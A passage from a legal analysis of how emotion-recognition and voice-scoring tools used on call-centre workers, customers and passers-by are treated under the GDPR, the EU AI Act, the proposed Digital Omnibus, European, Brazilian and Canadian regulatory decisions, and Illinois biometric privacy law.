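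WHOOP kept its product, but the FDA did not find that the device rules do not apply to it. The agency wrote only that it does not intend to enforce them. The letter does not cover other products or later modifications. WHOOP also had to change more than its wording, since a new dial changes what users learn from the number.

The episode only partly applies to emotion inference. Purpose also matters in other areas of US law, including some statutes on lie detectors, but the link between measurement and conclusion was unusually close in the blood pressure case. Hypertension is by definition blood pressure above normal, so the reading is nearly the diagnosis. Anger is not defined as a lowered brow, and Barrett and colleagues found that each often occurs without the other. A regulator would therefore struggle to argue that pitch is inherently associated with frustration. The argument from design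 applies more easily. If the call-centre tool displays "vocal tension" on a dial that turns orange at 0.7, the maker has told the supervisor which voices to treat as a concern.

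## Inferred and special-category data under the GDPR

What a manual says about a product can decide whether the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition apply to that product. The manual matters much less under the GDPR, which regulates what a company does with information about people, whatever the maker calls the software. Both laws apply side by side, since the AI Act provides that it "shall not affect" the GDPR. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, complying with one does not automatically mean complying with the other.

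### A wrong score is still personal data

The leading case on opinions about people is *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the accountants' institute for the personal data it held on him. The institute refused to hand over his exam script, and the Irish data protection commissioner agreed that the script was not personal data. The Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. "Any information" about a person includes opinions and assessments if they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect.

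Like the examiner's comment, an affect score such as "Frustrated 0.82" relates to a call-centre agent by its content, because it describes her, by its purpose, because the call centre wants to evaluate her, and by its effect, because she may lose a bonus. Any one of these links is enough for the score to relate to her. If the maker changes the output to "vocal tension 0.8" or "pitch up 22%", the purpose and effect stay the same, so the output still relates to her.

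An emotion score can be personal data even if it is wrong. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would make no sense if inaccurate data were not personal data. A vendor therefore cannot take its scores outside the GDPR by citing research that facial expressions are unreliable signs of emotion.

After *Nowak*, a vendor has only a weak argument that *YS* (C-141/12, 2014) keeps its score from being personal data. In *YS*, applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the legal analysis in their files. The Court held that the facts about them in the analysis were personal data but the analysis itself was not. A vendor could say that its score is likewise only an analysis, but so is an examiner's comment, which *Nowak* treated as personal data. The score also evaluates the agent's voice, not a point of law.

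Using the score to rank agents is also profiling under Article 4(4), the definition that the AI Act adopts. The definition does not mention emotions, but its examples include behaviour, which is enough to cover this use. A maker who renames "frustration" as "vocal behaviour" is therefore using a term that the definition lists.

### Emotion is missing from Article 9

The vendor is in a stronger position under Article 9(1), which does not list emotions among the special categories of data. The ban covers data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used for unique identification.

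Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga therefore conclude that emotion data are never special-category data as such, and that protection depends on the input data. They classify heart rate as health data based on Recital 35 of the GDPR, which includes a person's "physiological or biomedical state".

Suppose two employers use tools that both report "frustrated 0.82" for an employee, one from a headset and the other from a wristband. The employer using the headset needs only a lawful basis under Article 6, which can be a legitimate interest that outweighs the employee's interests. The employer using the wristband also needs an exception under Article 9(2), and legitimate interests are not among them. Explicit consent is an exception, but an employee who fears for her job can hardly give it freely. The employer using the wristband therefore has almost no lawful way to rank staff by their scores.

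Horiuchi reports that, to close this gap, UNESCO's non-binding 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology calls on states to consider treating data as sensitive if they allow inferences about mental states, even if the data do not come from the nervous system.

Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga are right about the list, but "never" is too strong for emotion scores. Article 4(15) defines health data as personal data related to physical or mental health that "reveal information about his or her health status". An emotion score can reveal such information regardless of which sensor produced it. Whether it does depends on how much deduction the word "reveal" allows, and the Court of Justice has interpreted it broadly.

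### A spouse's name, a website visit and a box of tablets

In *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), a Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online. The published details could include the name of a spouse or partner. Names are not on the Article 9 list, but a reader can often infer a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The Court held that publishing such names is processing of special-category data. The judgment extends "reveal" to information that emerges "following an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing", as quoted in *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025) by noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna.

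*Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023) arose from a decision by the German competition authority against Facebook, which was collecting data about users' visits to other websites and apps and linking the data to their accounts. Some of those sites concerned sensitive matters, such as health or gay dating. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the collected data can reveal such information, and left it to the German court to decide whether they did. It added that the ban applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. This weakens vendors' usual defences that the score may be wrong and that they did not intend to learn anything sensitive.

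*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024) concerned a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription, pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon. A competitor sued because the pharmacist had not obtained customers' explicit consent to process health data. The Court held that customers' names, delivery addresses and details of the medicines they ordered are health data, even if it is only probable, not certain, that the customer will take the medicines. It disagreed with Advocate General Szpunar, who had advised that an order supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about anyone's health, since people also buy medicines for relatives or to keep at home.

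### "Vocal tension", "low mood" and "burnout risk"

"Burnout risk 0.7" is the easiest of these scores to classify. Recital 35 covers "disease risk" and a person's future health, so a prediction can be health data. Health data only have to relate to mental health and reveal something about it, and an employer who wants to know who is close to burnout is seeking that kind of information. The maker could object that the World Health Organization classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon and not as a medical condition, but the definition of health data doesn't require a medical condition.

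The score may still be a poor guide to burnout. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are burnt out, and the tool flags 40 of them along with 190 of the others. Only 40 of the 230 flagged agents, or 17%, are burnt out. Under *Meta Platforms*, it does not matter whether the information is correct, which weakens the argument a vendor could make that the flags are too unreliable to reveal anyone's health. Each of the 230 agents now has a health risk recorded next to her name, and the 190 who were wrongly flagged arguably need protection most.

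"Low mood" can describe a bad afternoon or a symptom. Doctors diagnose depression partly from low mood that lasts most of the day for at least two weeks. One low-mood score of 0.6 after a difficult call is therefore weak evidence of an agent's health, but thirty daily scores of 0.6 may allow her manager to deduce that she is ill. A call centre can limit what managers can infer by deleting each score at the end of the shift and keeping no averages, but not by renaming the score "low energy" and keeping the thirty values.

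Describing a "vocal tension" score as a measurement can make Article 9 more likely to apply, as with wearable sensors. If the maker trained the score on people's ratings of frustration, it is an emotion score and probably outside Article 9. If the score instead measures muscular effort in the larynx, as the maker may prefer to say under the AI Act, it describes a physiological state, which Recital 35 lists as health data. A court might still hesitate to treat every strained voice as health data, since healthy people strain their voices too. But a rising series of scores could point to a voice disorder, and the maker's brochure would then be good evidence that the score measures the body.

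The name matters mainly as evidence. "Burnout risk" makes the inference obvious, whereas a regulator would have to prove that an "energy index" reveals the same thing. The training data could prove this, for example if the maker fitted the index to employees' answers on a burnout questionnaire.

### Whether intention should matter

*OT* and the later judgments support the view that Article 9 applies whenever someone can deduce a matter it lists from the data and their context, whatever the company intended. In noyb's view, people who keep an illness or their sexual orientation secret particularly need this protection, because others can learn of it only by deduction. One of its examples is an employer who works out from toilet-break statistics that an employee is ill. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, describes a courier company that tracks work phones and notices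 an employee's regular lunchtime visits to a clinic.

Critics reply that this makes nearly all data sensitive. A surname or an accent on a recorded call can suggest ethnic origin. On the broadest reading, a call centre would need an Article 9 exception to keep a staff list. *Meta Platforms* makes the problem worse, because the Court also held that the ban covers a whole dataset if the company collects it as a block and cannot separate the one sensitive item from the rest.

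An intention test would avoid this result. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, took a similar approach in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. Footage of a person wearing glasses or using a wheelchair is not special-category data, but becomes so if the operator uses it to infer something about the person's health. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) identified intention and the reliability of the inference as the two disputed conditions. The *Meta Platforms* judgment has since made it hard to argue that either is required.

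An intention test would also give the measurement claim a legal effect it now lacks. The maker of a "vocal tension" measure could say it never meant to detect illness, while an employer who counts toilet breaks could not.

The Court has not settled when data counts as capable of revealing sensitive information. A reader could draw the inference from the spouse's name, the website's subject or the name of the medicine without special tools. Predicting depression from a recording of an agent's voice may be possible with a trained model, but the call centre may never have or use one. A court could borrow the test for identifying people and ask which means of deduction the company is reasonably likely to use. That test would exempt the unanalysed recording but not the spouse's name. It would not help a vendor whose software has already turned the recording into "burnout risk 0.7", because the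 software has already made the deduction.

### Duties that apply to any score

Even if a score is outside Article 9, the call centre needs a lawful basis under Article 6. Employees can rarely consent freely, and a call centre can perform an employment contract without scoring anyone's voice. The remaining basis is legitimate interests, which requires the employer to show that the processing is necessary and that its interests outweigh the agent's. Hungary's data protection authority rejected such a balancing test in its Budapest Bank decision, which concerned recorded customer calls. An employer can hardly have a legitimate interest in emotion inference that the AI Act bans.

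Processing must also be fair. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga identify elements of fairness from the EDPB's guidance and decisions, including people's reasonable expectations, the balance of power and the avoidance of deception. They conclude that assessing job candidates' emotions from video interviews would probably be unfair. By the same reasoning, an employer who tells agents that it "monitors voice quality" and then ranks them by predicted frustration has misled them, and the label may itself be evidence of a breach.

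Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga also see a loophole in the duty to inform. For inferred data, a company must state the purpose and the category, such as "emotion data", but not which emotions its system detected. This is true of the notice an agent receives in advance, but her scores are personal data, so she can request a copy under Article 15. The loophole therefore mainly affects people who do not know to ask.

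Emotion-recognition software is often inaccurate, but the GDPR's accuracy requirement is hard to enforce against it. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga cite a test of eight commercial face-analysis programs that recognised the correct emotion in only 48% to 62% of cases and did worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. Under *Nowak*, however, the purpose of the data determines how accurate they have to be. Nowak could not have used his right of rectification to correct his exam answers afterwards, and the examiner's comments would have been inaccurate if, for example, they had misrecorded the examiner's opinion. A vendor could similarly argue that "frustrated 0.82" is accurate because it faithfully records what the model predicted. The best reply is that the call centre uses the score to rank agents, not to document the model's behaviour, so the score has to be right about the agents.

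Wachter and Mittelstadt see this as a structural weakness. They argue that the case law protects people's control over the data that go into an assessment much better than their ability to contest the assessment itself. They propose a "right to reasonable inferences" for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are reliable. People could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

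For the call-centre tool, the company would have to explain why a tense voice is relevant to assessing an agent's work. Calling the score a measurement would not explain that. But the proposal is not law, and it would be weak in practice because the company would write its own justification. A vendor with a polished validation report could probably satisfy a reader who had no access to the model.

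Article 35 of the GDPR already requires something similar. A company must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks and safeguards, if its processing is likely to pose a high risk to people. The article specifically includes systematic and extensive evaluation of personal aspects, based on automated processing, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Ranking every agent on every call to decide on bonuses and warnings very probably qualifies.

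The impact assessment is required even if a supervisor takes the final decision. Article 22 is narrower, giving people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A formal warning probably has such effects, but a suggestion to take a break does not. The right has exceptions for contracts, authorisation by law and explicit consent, but these decisions may use special-category data only under stricter conditions.

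In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a case about a German credit-scoring agency, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when an employer responds, as employers often do, that a person makes the decision. It probably applies if the supervisor approves the tool's ranking every month without listening to a call, but probably not if she listens to the calls and sometimes overrules the ranking.

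An agent subject to an automated decision can also demand an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a woman was refused a mobile phone contract because of a credit score. The Court held that the company must clearly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that disclosing a complex formula is not enough. A call centre asked to explain a "vocal tension" score may therefore have to say what the score represents, which is difficult to do honestly without mentioning that people rated the training recordings for frustration.

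### How far the Digital Omnibus has gone

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. An internal draft leaked in November 2025 would have limited most of Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a listed matter about a specific person. The same limit would have applied to health data. According to the draft, ordinary GDPR protection is sufficient when someone can discover an illness only by comparison or deduction, or when the information does not concern a person "with certainty". noyb noticed that this wording closely followed the sentence in *OT* but reversed its meaning.

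The leaked draft went further than an intention test. It would have removed special protection from inferred data even when a company deduced an illness on purpose. A score such as "burnout risk 0.7" might have fallen outside Article 9 without the maker having to rename it, because a probability is uncertain.

The Commission dropped this change before publishing its proposal on 19 November 2025 (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* calls the dropped change the most controversial proposal in the leak.

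| | Leaked draft | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Depends on whether the particular company can identify the person | Same approach | Keeps the current definition |
| Scope of Article 9 | Mostly data that "directly reveal" a listed matter | Keeps the current scope | No narrowing |
| New exceptions to Article 9 | AI development and operation; identity checks | Includes AI development | AI training and identity checks, with added safeguards |

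The proposed definition of personal data mattered most to vendors that receive recordings under codes such as "agent 4471". Under the leaked version, information would not become personal for a company merely because a later recipient could identify someone. A vendor that returns coded scores to an employer with a staff list could have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. noyb warned that companies would split up their services to avoid the regulation.

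The member states rejected the new definition. *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early Council draft had already deleted it. The Council also removed a provision letting the Commission specify when pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a Truth on the Market commentary that had supported both provisions, objects that this leaves the scope of the law to the body that enforces it. But the idea partly survives in the presidency's compromise text of 21 May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under one recital, a company assesses identifiability according to its own "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities". The text also calls for an EDPB opinion on pseudonymisation.

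The new exception for AI would be of limited help to affect-detection vendors. In the May text, it covers sensitive data that remain in a training set incidentally, despite measures to avoid them, but not sensitive data that are necessary for the purpose. A vendor that trains a model on the voices of people with depression to detect depression would still need one of the existing exceptions.

The same text would also clarify that Article 22 allows a company to leave a decision entirely to a machine, even if a human could have taken it, provided the article's conditions are met. The leaked draft would have let companies refuse access requests from people who use their rights for purposes other than data protection, which could have included an agent preparing to challenge a warning. The May text instead requires the company to demonstrate an abusive intention. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's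 *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their employment rights and that, according to a European Trade Union Institute study, the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection.

On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

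The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus. Its lead negotiators presented a first draft report on 13 July 2026 (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*), and MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* describes a draft that would strengthen privacy protections. Members then tabled amendments, and noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 on the GDPR and ePrivacy rules alone. Final negotiations with the Council cannot begin until Parliament agrees its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Until those negotiations produce a law, the current definitions and the Court's broad reading of "reveal" continue to apply.

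## How data protection authorities have judged the measurement claim

Authorities were ruling on affect detection before the EU adopted the AI Act. The decision closest to the call-centre tool came on 8 February 2022, when Hungary's data protection authority (NAIH) fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, for running voice-analysis software on its customer service calls. *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2025), a survey by the law firm CMS, still listed the fine as the country's highest under the GDPR.

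### The bank that ranked its callers

According to NAIH's summary of the case, available as the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords, estimated each caller's emotional state, and listed the callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees marked customers on the list, and customer service rang them to ask what was wrong. The results stayed linked to the recordings for 45 days.

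Budapest Bank's software worked from ordinary measurements, such as silences, people talking over each other, and the speed, volume and tone of speech, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). Version A of the call-centre tool only reports such measurements, whereas the bank's software used them to rank people by anger.

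The bank argued that its system stored no identifiable personal data. This goes further than vendors' usual claim that the data are not biometric, because it would take the system outside the GDPR altogether. Lewis Silkin reports that NAIH rejected the argument on the facts, since each call had a unique number that led back to a customer and staff could replay the recording. The system's purpose was to call particular customers back, so the defence was unlikely to succeed.

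NAIH therefore treated the scores as personal data and the analysis as profiling. It found that the bank had breached GDPR rules on lawful basis, purpose limitation, transparency, the right to object, the controller's general responsibility and data protection by design. It did not find a breach of Article 9, the GDPR's ban on processing special-category data. The rules the bank breached all apply to ordinary personal data, so NAIH did not have to decide whether an emotion is sensitive information.

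Accounts of the decision differ on whether the software made automated decisions. The bank had stated in its impact assessment that it made none. According to Lewis Silkin, NAIH disagreed because the ranking influenced the employees who chose whom to call, a conclusion the firm finds hard to reconcile with the word "solely" in Article 22. But the EDPB's list of breaches does not include Article 22, and NAIH had accepted early in the decision that the software made no direct decision about anyone. The better reading is that NAIH ruled against the bank without making any finding under Article 22.

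The bank had almost no defence on transparency. It admitted that it had not told callers about the analysis, and said that telling them would have made the introduction to each call too long. Its privacy notice gave only quality assurance and complaint prevention as reasons for recording calls. Necz (2022), in the Hungarian journal article *A mesterséges intelligencia felhasználásával történő adatkezelések egyes sajátos szempontjai*, concludes from the decision that a company may not use AI voice analysis to check callers' emotional state in a way that is opaque to them.

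Callers also had no technical way to object. NAIH regarded the call-backs as partly marketing, because the bank wanted to keep dissatisfied customers. People have an unconditional right to object to direct marketing. Lewis Silkin calls this interpretation broad, "although probably correct". It could affect many customer analytics vendors, because retaining customers is a common reason to buy such software.

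The bank relied on legitimate interests as its lawful basis, citing customer retention and internal efficiency. CMS explains that the bank had not separated the processing for these two aims in its privacy notice or when weighing its interests against its customers'. In its impact assessment, the bank recognised a high risk but did not examine whether the analysis was proportionate. Kozma and Almasy add in *Record GDPR Fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority* that NAIH refused to accept legitimate interests as a "last resort" for companies that have no other basis.

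The authority also found that the software was poor at predicting customers' emotions, according to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* (2022). It considered emotion analysis acceptable only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as some treatment of patients. This is stricter than the AI Act, which does not ban the analysis of customers' emotions.

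Vendors' disclaimers are risky for their customers. A bank cannot use a score to find dissatisfied callers if the score does not track dissatisfaction, so the analysis fails the necessity test for legitimate interests. If the vendor states in its documentation that the scores do not show what anyone feels, an authority can cite this against the company that bought the software. The company could reply that it only wants to know which callers sound angry, but it would then have to explain why that justifies analysing every call.

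The bank's software also analysed employees' voices to measure their performance. Lewis Silkin reports that NAIH criticised the lack of safeguards for employees and ordered the bank to inform them and process their data only as far as the purpose required. Since February 2025, an employer that inferred employees' emotions in this way would also breach the AI Act's workplace ban.

NAIH ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and to bring the rest of the processing into line with the GDPR within 60 days. The difference between measurement and inference thus affected the remedy, but it did not help the bank avoid liability. If the bank had removed the emotion score and kept a count of silences, it would have complied with the first part of the order, but it would still have had to inform callers, let them object and write a proper balancing test.

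A court seems to have later upheld the decision, according to Liber and Bereczki (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. CMS says more generally that companies have appealed Hungary's highest fines "quite successfully", which seems inconsistent with a court upholding this one, the highest of all. Liber and Bereczki's statement is probably more reliable because it is about this particular case.

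### Anonymous streets in Trento

The Italian city of Trento also said that its data identified nobody. It took part in two EU-funded research projects on detecting threats in public places. In MARVEL, software analysed street camera footage and sound from microphones to flag events that might endanger public safety. In PROTECTOR, which was about the security of places of worship, the city used camera footage without sound. It also collected hateful posts and comments from social media and analysed them for negative emotions.

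On 11 January 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, declared the processing unlawful. It fined the city €50,000, according to Statewatch's *Italy*. Caso (2024) comments on the decision in *Verso una città smart e dispotica*.

The city had argued that it anonymised the material immediately after collecting it. Rappler's *Italy fines city* reports that the Garante found the data insufficiently anonymous and objected to the city sharing them with third parties. In an audio recording, for example, software can disguise a speaker's voice but leave her words intact, so she can still be identified if she mentions her street and her doctor's name. The GDPR also covers the brief processing before anonymisation.

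The Garante also found that the city had no legal basis. A public authority needs a law that supports its data processing, and scientific research is not one of the municipality's official tasks. The processing would have been unlawful for this reason even if the projects had looked only for abandoned bags. The Garante did not penalise the city for a third project, PRECRISIS, because the city had not yet processed any data for it.

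Trento is therefore a useful precedent on anonymity but a weak one on emotion, which played a small part in the case. The Garante recognised that the city had acted in good faith, and the city said it was considering an appeal. The mayor later still faced a written question about how the city had carried out the decision and who was responsible (Comune di Trento, *Attuazione del provvedimento del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, 2025).

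### "Detection, not recognition" in Brazil and Canada

Face detection means finding a face in a picture, and face recognition means matching that face to a known person. Two companies outside Europe used this distinction as their main defence.

In 2018 ViaQuatro, the private operator of a São Paulo metro line, installed platform doors with advertising screens and cameras. Software estimated the gender, age range and emotional reaction of passengers who faced the screens. When the consumer organisation Idec sued, ViaQuatro answered that the software only detected faces and did not recognise anyone or store images. A court ordered the company to switch the cameras off that September. In 2021 it ruled for Idec and awarded R$100,000 in collective damages, because ViaQuatro had used passengers' images for commercial purposes without informing them or obtaining their consent. The São Paulo appeal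 court increased the damages to R$500,000 in 2023. The distinction between detection and recognition did not address the passengers' complaint that the operator was testing advertisements on them when they had come to take a train.

The Canadian case concerned Cadillac Fairview, a property company that put cameras inside the electronic directories of twelve shopping centres. The practice became public in 2018 after a visitor to a Calgary mall noticed face-analysis software running in a window on a directory screen. The company called the technology "anonymous video analytics". It said it collected no personal information because the software estimated only age and gender and the cameras deleted each image of a face after a moment.

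In October 2020, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia rejected Cadillac Fairview's account. They found that capturing a face is collection, however briefly it is done. The software also converted each face into a string of numbers specific to that face, which they regarded as biometric information. A supplier had kept about five million of these strings on a server, apparently for no purpose, and Cadillac Fairview said it had not known. The commissioners held that the company needed express consent, but it had relied on stickers on the mall doors that referred visitors to its privacy policy.

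The commissioners had no power to fine the company over these findings. The company had already removed the software, but it refused to promise to ask for express consent if it used such technology again.

Cadillac Fairview may have believed its own description, since it only wanted a count of visitors by age and gender. But to produce that count, the software computed the kind of data that can be used to recognise a person, and those data remained on the supplier's server afterwards. To find this, an auditor would have had to examine what the software stored at each step, because the report sent to the marketing department did not show it.

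### Advice from France, the UK and the Netherlands

Regulators' guidance treats the distinction between detecting and recognising with more sympathy than these decisions do, but rarely lets it settle the matter.

The French authority, the CNIL, published its position in July 2022 on "augmented" cameras, which use software to analyse people or their behaviour, for instance to count them, estimate their age or spot someone who has fallen. The CNIL accepted that such software differs from facial recognition because it does not aim to identify anyone uniquely. It still regarded the images as personal data, and saw a danger in cameras that can analyse everyone in a street at once.

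The CNIL's main objection was that passers-by cannot in practice exercise their right to object to processing based on legitimate interests or a public task, because the camera has already analysed them. Some suppliers had proposed that people shake their heads at the camera to refuse. The CNIL did not accept this, since it puts the burden on the public and forces people to display their refusal to everyone around them.

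Two main groups of uses remain permissible. French law can restrict the right to object when data is used for statistics, so a metro operator may count passengers to adjust its trains if the output is an aggregate and nobody uses it to act on an individual. Other uses that give people no way to object require a law. Parliament passed one in 2023 for the Paris Olympics, allowing a trial of software that flagged listed events, such as abandoned objects and crowd surges, without facial recognition. By the CNIL's reasoning, a billboard could count the people in front of it but could not choose an advertisement based on a passer-by's mood, even if its maker described the mood as a measurement of lip corners.

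In July 2025 the CNIL applied a similar necessity test to cameras that estimate the age of customers in tobacco shops. It found them neither necessary nor proportionate, because shopkeepers have to check customers' ages anyway and an estimate does not prove age. The same objection would apply to a tool that flags tense calls for a supervisor who was already going to review them.

In October 2022, Stephen Bonner, deputy commissioner of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said that emotion-analysis technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". The ICO described analysis of gaze, facial movements, gait, heartbeat and skin moisture as riskier than using biometrics to verify identity, because it can draw on subconscious responses and may discriminate against people. The ICO also said it had yet to see an emotion AI system that satisfied data protection law. A vendor cannot answer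 this warning by saying that it only tracks gaze or skin moisture, because the warning covers analysis of those signals.

The ICO's later guidance has not supplied the details. Its February 2024 guidance on biometric data covers systems that recognise people, so it offers little to a company whose software scores voices without identifying the speakers. In its June 2025 AI and biometrics strategy, the ICO returned to systems that infer subjective traits, intentions or emotions from physical or behavioural characteristics, and said it would set a high bar for their lawful use. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's workplace ban, so a British employer still has to rely on general data protection rules and the ICO's earlier warning about immature technology.

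The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), examined the science in more detail. In a July 2025 report on AI risks, it reviewed emotion recognition in customer service calls, wearable devices and language models, and called the technology dubious and risky. It argued that developers build these systems on disputed assumptions, above all that emotions are measurable and look or sound the same in everyone. A fast heartbeat does not always signal fear, nor a loud voice anger. The AP also found that people often do not know that a company is analysing their emotions or which data it uses.

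The AP agrees with vendors that signals are poor evidence of feelings, as Barrett and colleagues had argued about faces. Vendors argue from this that they infer nothing about a person's feelings, whereas the AP questions why anyone should run the analysis. The AP left the question of which uses are acceptable partly to politics, noting that a system can meet the legal requirements and still be undesirable.

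### The workplace ban in practice

Fines under the AI Act have been possible since 2 August 2025, six months after its bans took effect. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published a fine for breaching Article 5(1)(f). The closest steps to enforcement are a warning in Italy and inspections in Denmark.

The Italian case concerns Myndoor, a start-up near Milan. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026) describes Myndoor's product as a plug-in for Slack and Microsoft Teams that analyses the emotional content of workplace chat messages to infer employees' stress. In decision no. 342 of 14 May 2026, the Garante formally warned the company about the transmission of stress reports, even though the reports were aggregated. It invoked both the GDPR and the AI Act and imposed no fine. Under the GDPR, a warning means that planned processing is likely to break the law, so the decision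 does not find that Myndoor has already broken it.

The warning is a problem for vendors who rely on the Commission's view that the workplace ban does not cover the content of typed messages. Myndoor's plug-in read such messages, and the Garante still saw a problem under the AI Act. The Garante probably had the ban in mind, because the duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in May 2026. If so, it gave more weight than the Commission did to the ban's literal wording, which does not mention biometric data. Other authorities need not follow the Garante, and Italy has made its cybersecurity agency the main supervisor for the AI Act.

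Danish guidance sides with the Commission. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a leaflet from Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Danish agency for digital government, says the ban covers inferences from biometric data such as a voice or facial expressions. Employers and schools may record movements and facial expressions, according to the leaflet, but may not interpret emotions from them. The agency's longer guidance, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner*, takes its definition of biometric data from the AI Act and refers readers to the Commission's guidelines for details. A Danish employer that ran software like Myndoor's would therefore have official support under the AI Act, but would still have to comply with the GDPR.

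Like the Commission, the agency interprets the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly. The system must serve only those reasons and contribute substantially to people's lives and health.

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the agency had completed its first inspections concerning prohibited AI practices, including inspections in telemarketing. Telemarketers use call-centre software, so the agency may have been looking for emotion inference, but the choice of sector does not show that it was. According to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, the agency supervises five of the Act's prohibitions, including the one on manipulation, which is an equally plausible concern in telephone sales.

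### Which grounds decided the cases

| Case | Did the system infer emotions? | Main grounds for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Bank | Yes, from voices | No notice, no way to object, no valid lawful basis |
| Trento | Yes, from social media posts | No legal basis, inadequate anonymisation |
| ViaQuatro | Yes, from faces | No notice or consent |
| Cadillac Fairview | No, only age and gender | Biometric information without valid consent |

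Cadillac Fairview lost even though its software inferred no emotion, so removing emotion from a product's output would not have been enough to protect the others. The label had little effect in any of the cases. Calling the software "anonymous video analytics" did not make the Canadian data anonymous, and it may have made matters worse by leading the company to think it had nothing to check.

The authorities first considered whether the data were personal, because each organisation had argued in some form that its system identified nobody. The bank's argument failed because of a call number, and Cadillac Fairview's failed because of the codes on a server. Having found that the data were personal, the authorities turned to notice, consent and lawful basis, and easily found fault because the organisations had done so little. An authority can rule on all of these grounds without deciding whether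 a score is a measurement of the voice or a judgement about the speaker's mood.

That makes the decisions less useful in a closer case. If a call centre told its agents and callers exactly what version A records, gave them a real way to object and showed why it needed the figures, an authority would have to examine the score itself and what the supervisor does with it. A case under Article 5(1)(f) would raise the same question even if the employer had taken none of these steps, because neither notice nor consent lifts the workplace ban.

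## Biometric identifiers in US state law

Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), a court first considers whether a company collected an item on a short list. The list does not include emotions or other inferences about a person, so a vendor does not help its case on this question by showing that it infers no feelings. The vendor must show that it never produced a listed item or, in some courts, that the item could not identify anyone.

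### The list and what companies derive from it

Section 10 of the Act, the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10*, defines a biometric identifier as "a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". The list is closed, and the Act expressly excludes photographs, writing samples and physical descriptions such as height or eye colour. "Biometric information" means data that a company derives from a listed item, however the company converts or stores them. Unlike the definition of a biometric identifier, this definition requires that the information be "used to identify an individual".

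Suppose software locates 68 points on a job applicant's face and calculates from the distances between them that her brow is lowered. The set of distances is arguably a scan of face geometry, and so a biometric identifier. A maker who says its product measures only the geometry of the face is therefore describing it in almost the same words as the statute. The result, "brow lowered 0.35", is derived from the scan, so it counts as biometric information only if someone uses it to identify her. The score will usually fall outside both definitions, but the company may still be liable for the scan, even though the statute does not mention expressions.

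BIPA's exclusion for photographs seldom helps companies avoid the law. In a case against the face-search company Clearview AI, a court distinguished photographs, which BIPA does not protect, from the facial geometry that software extracts from them, according to Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*.

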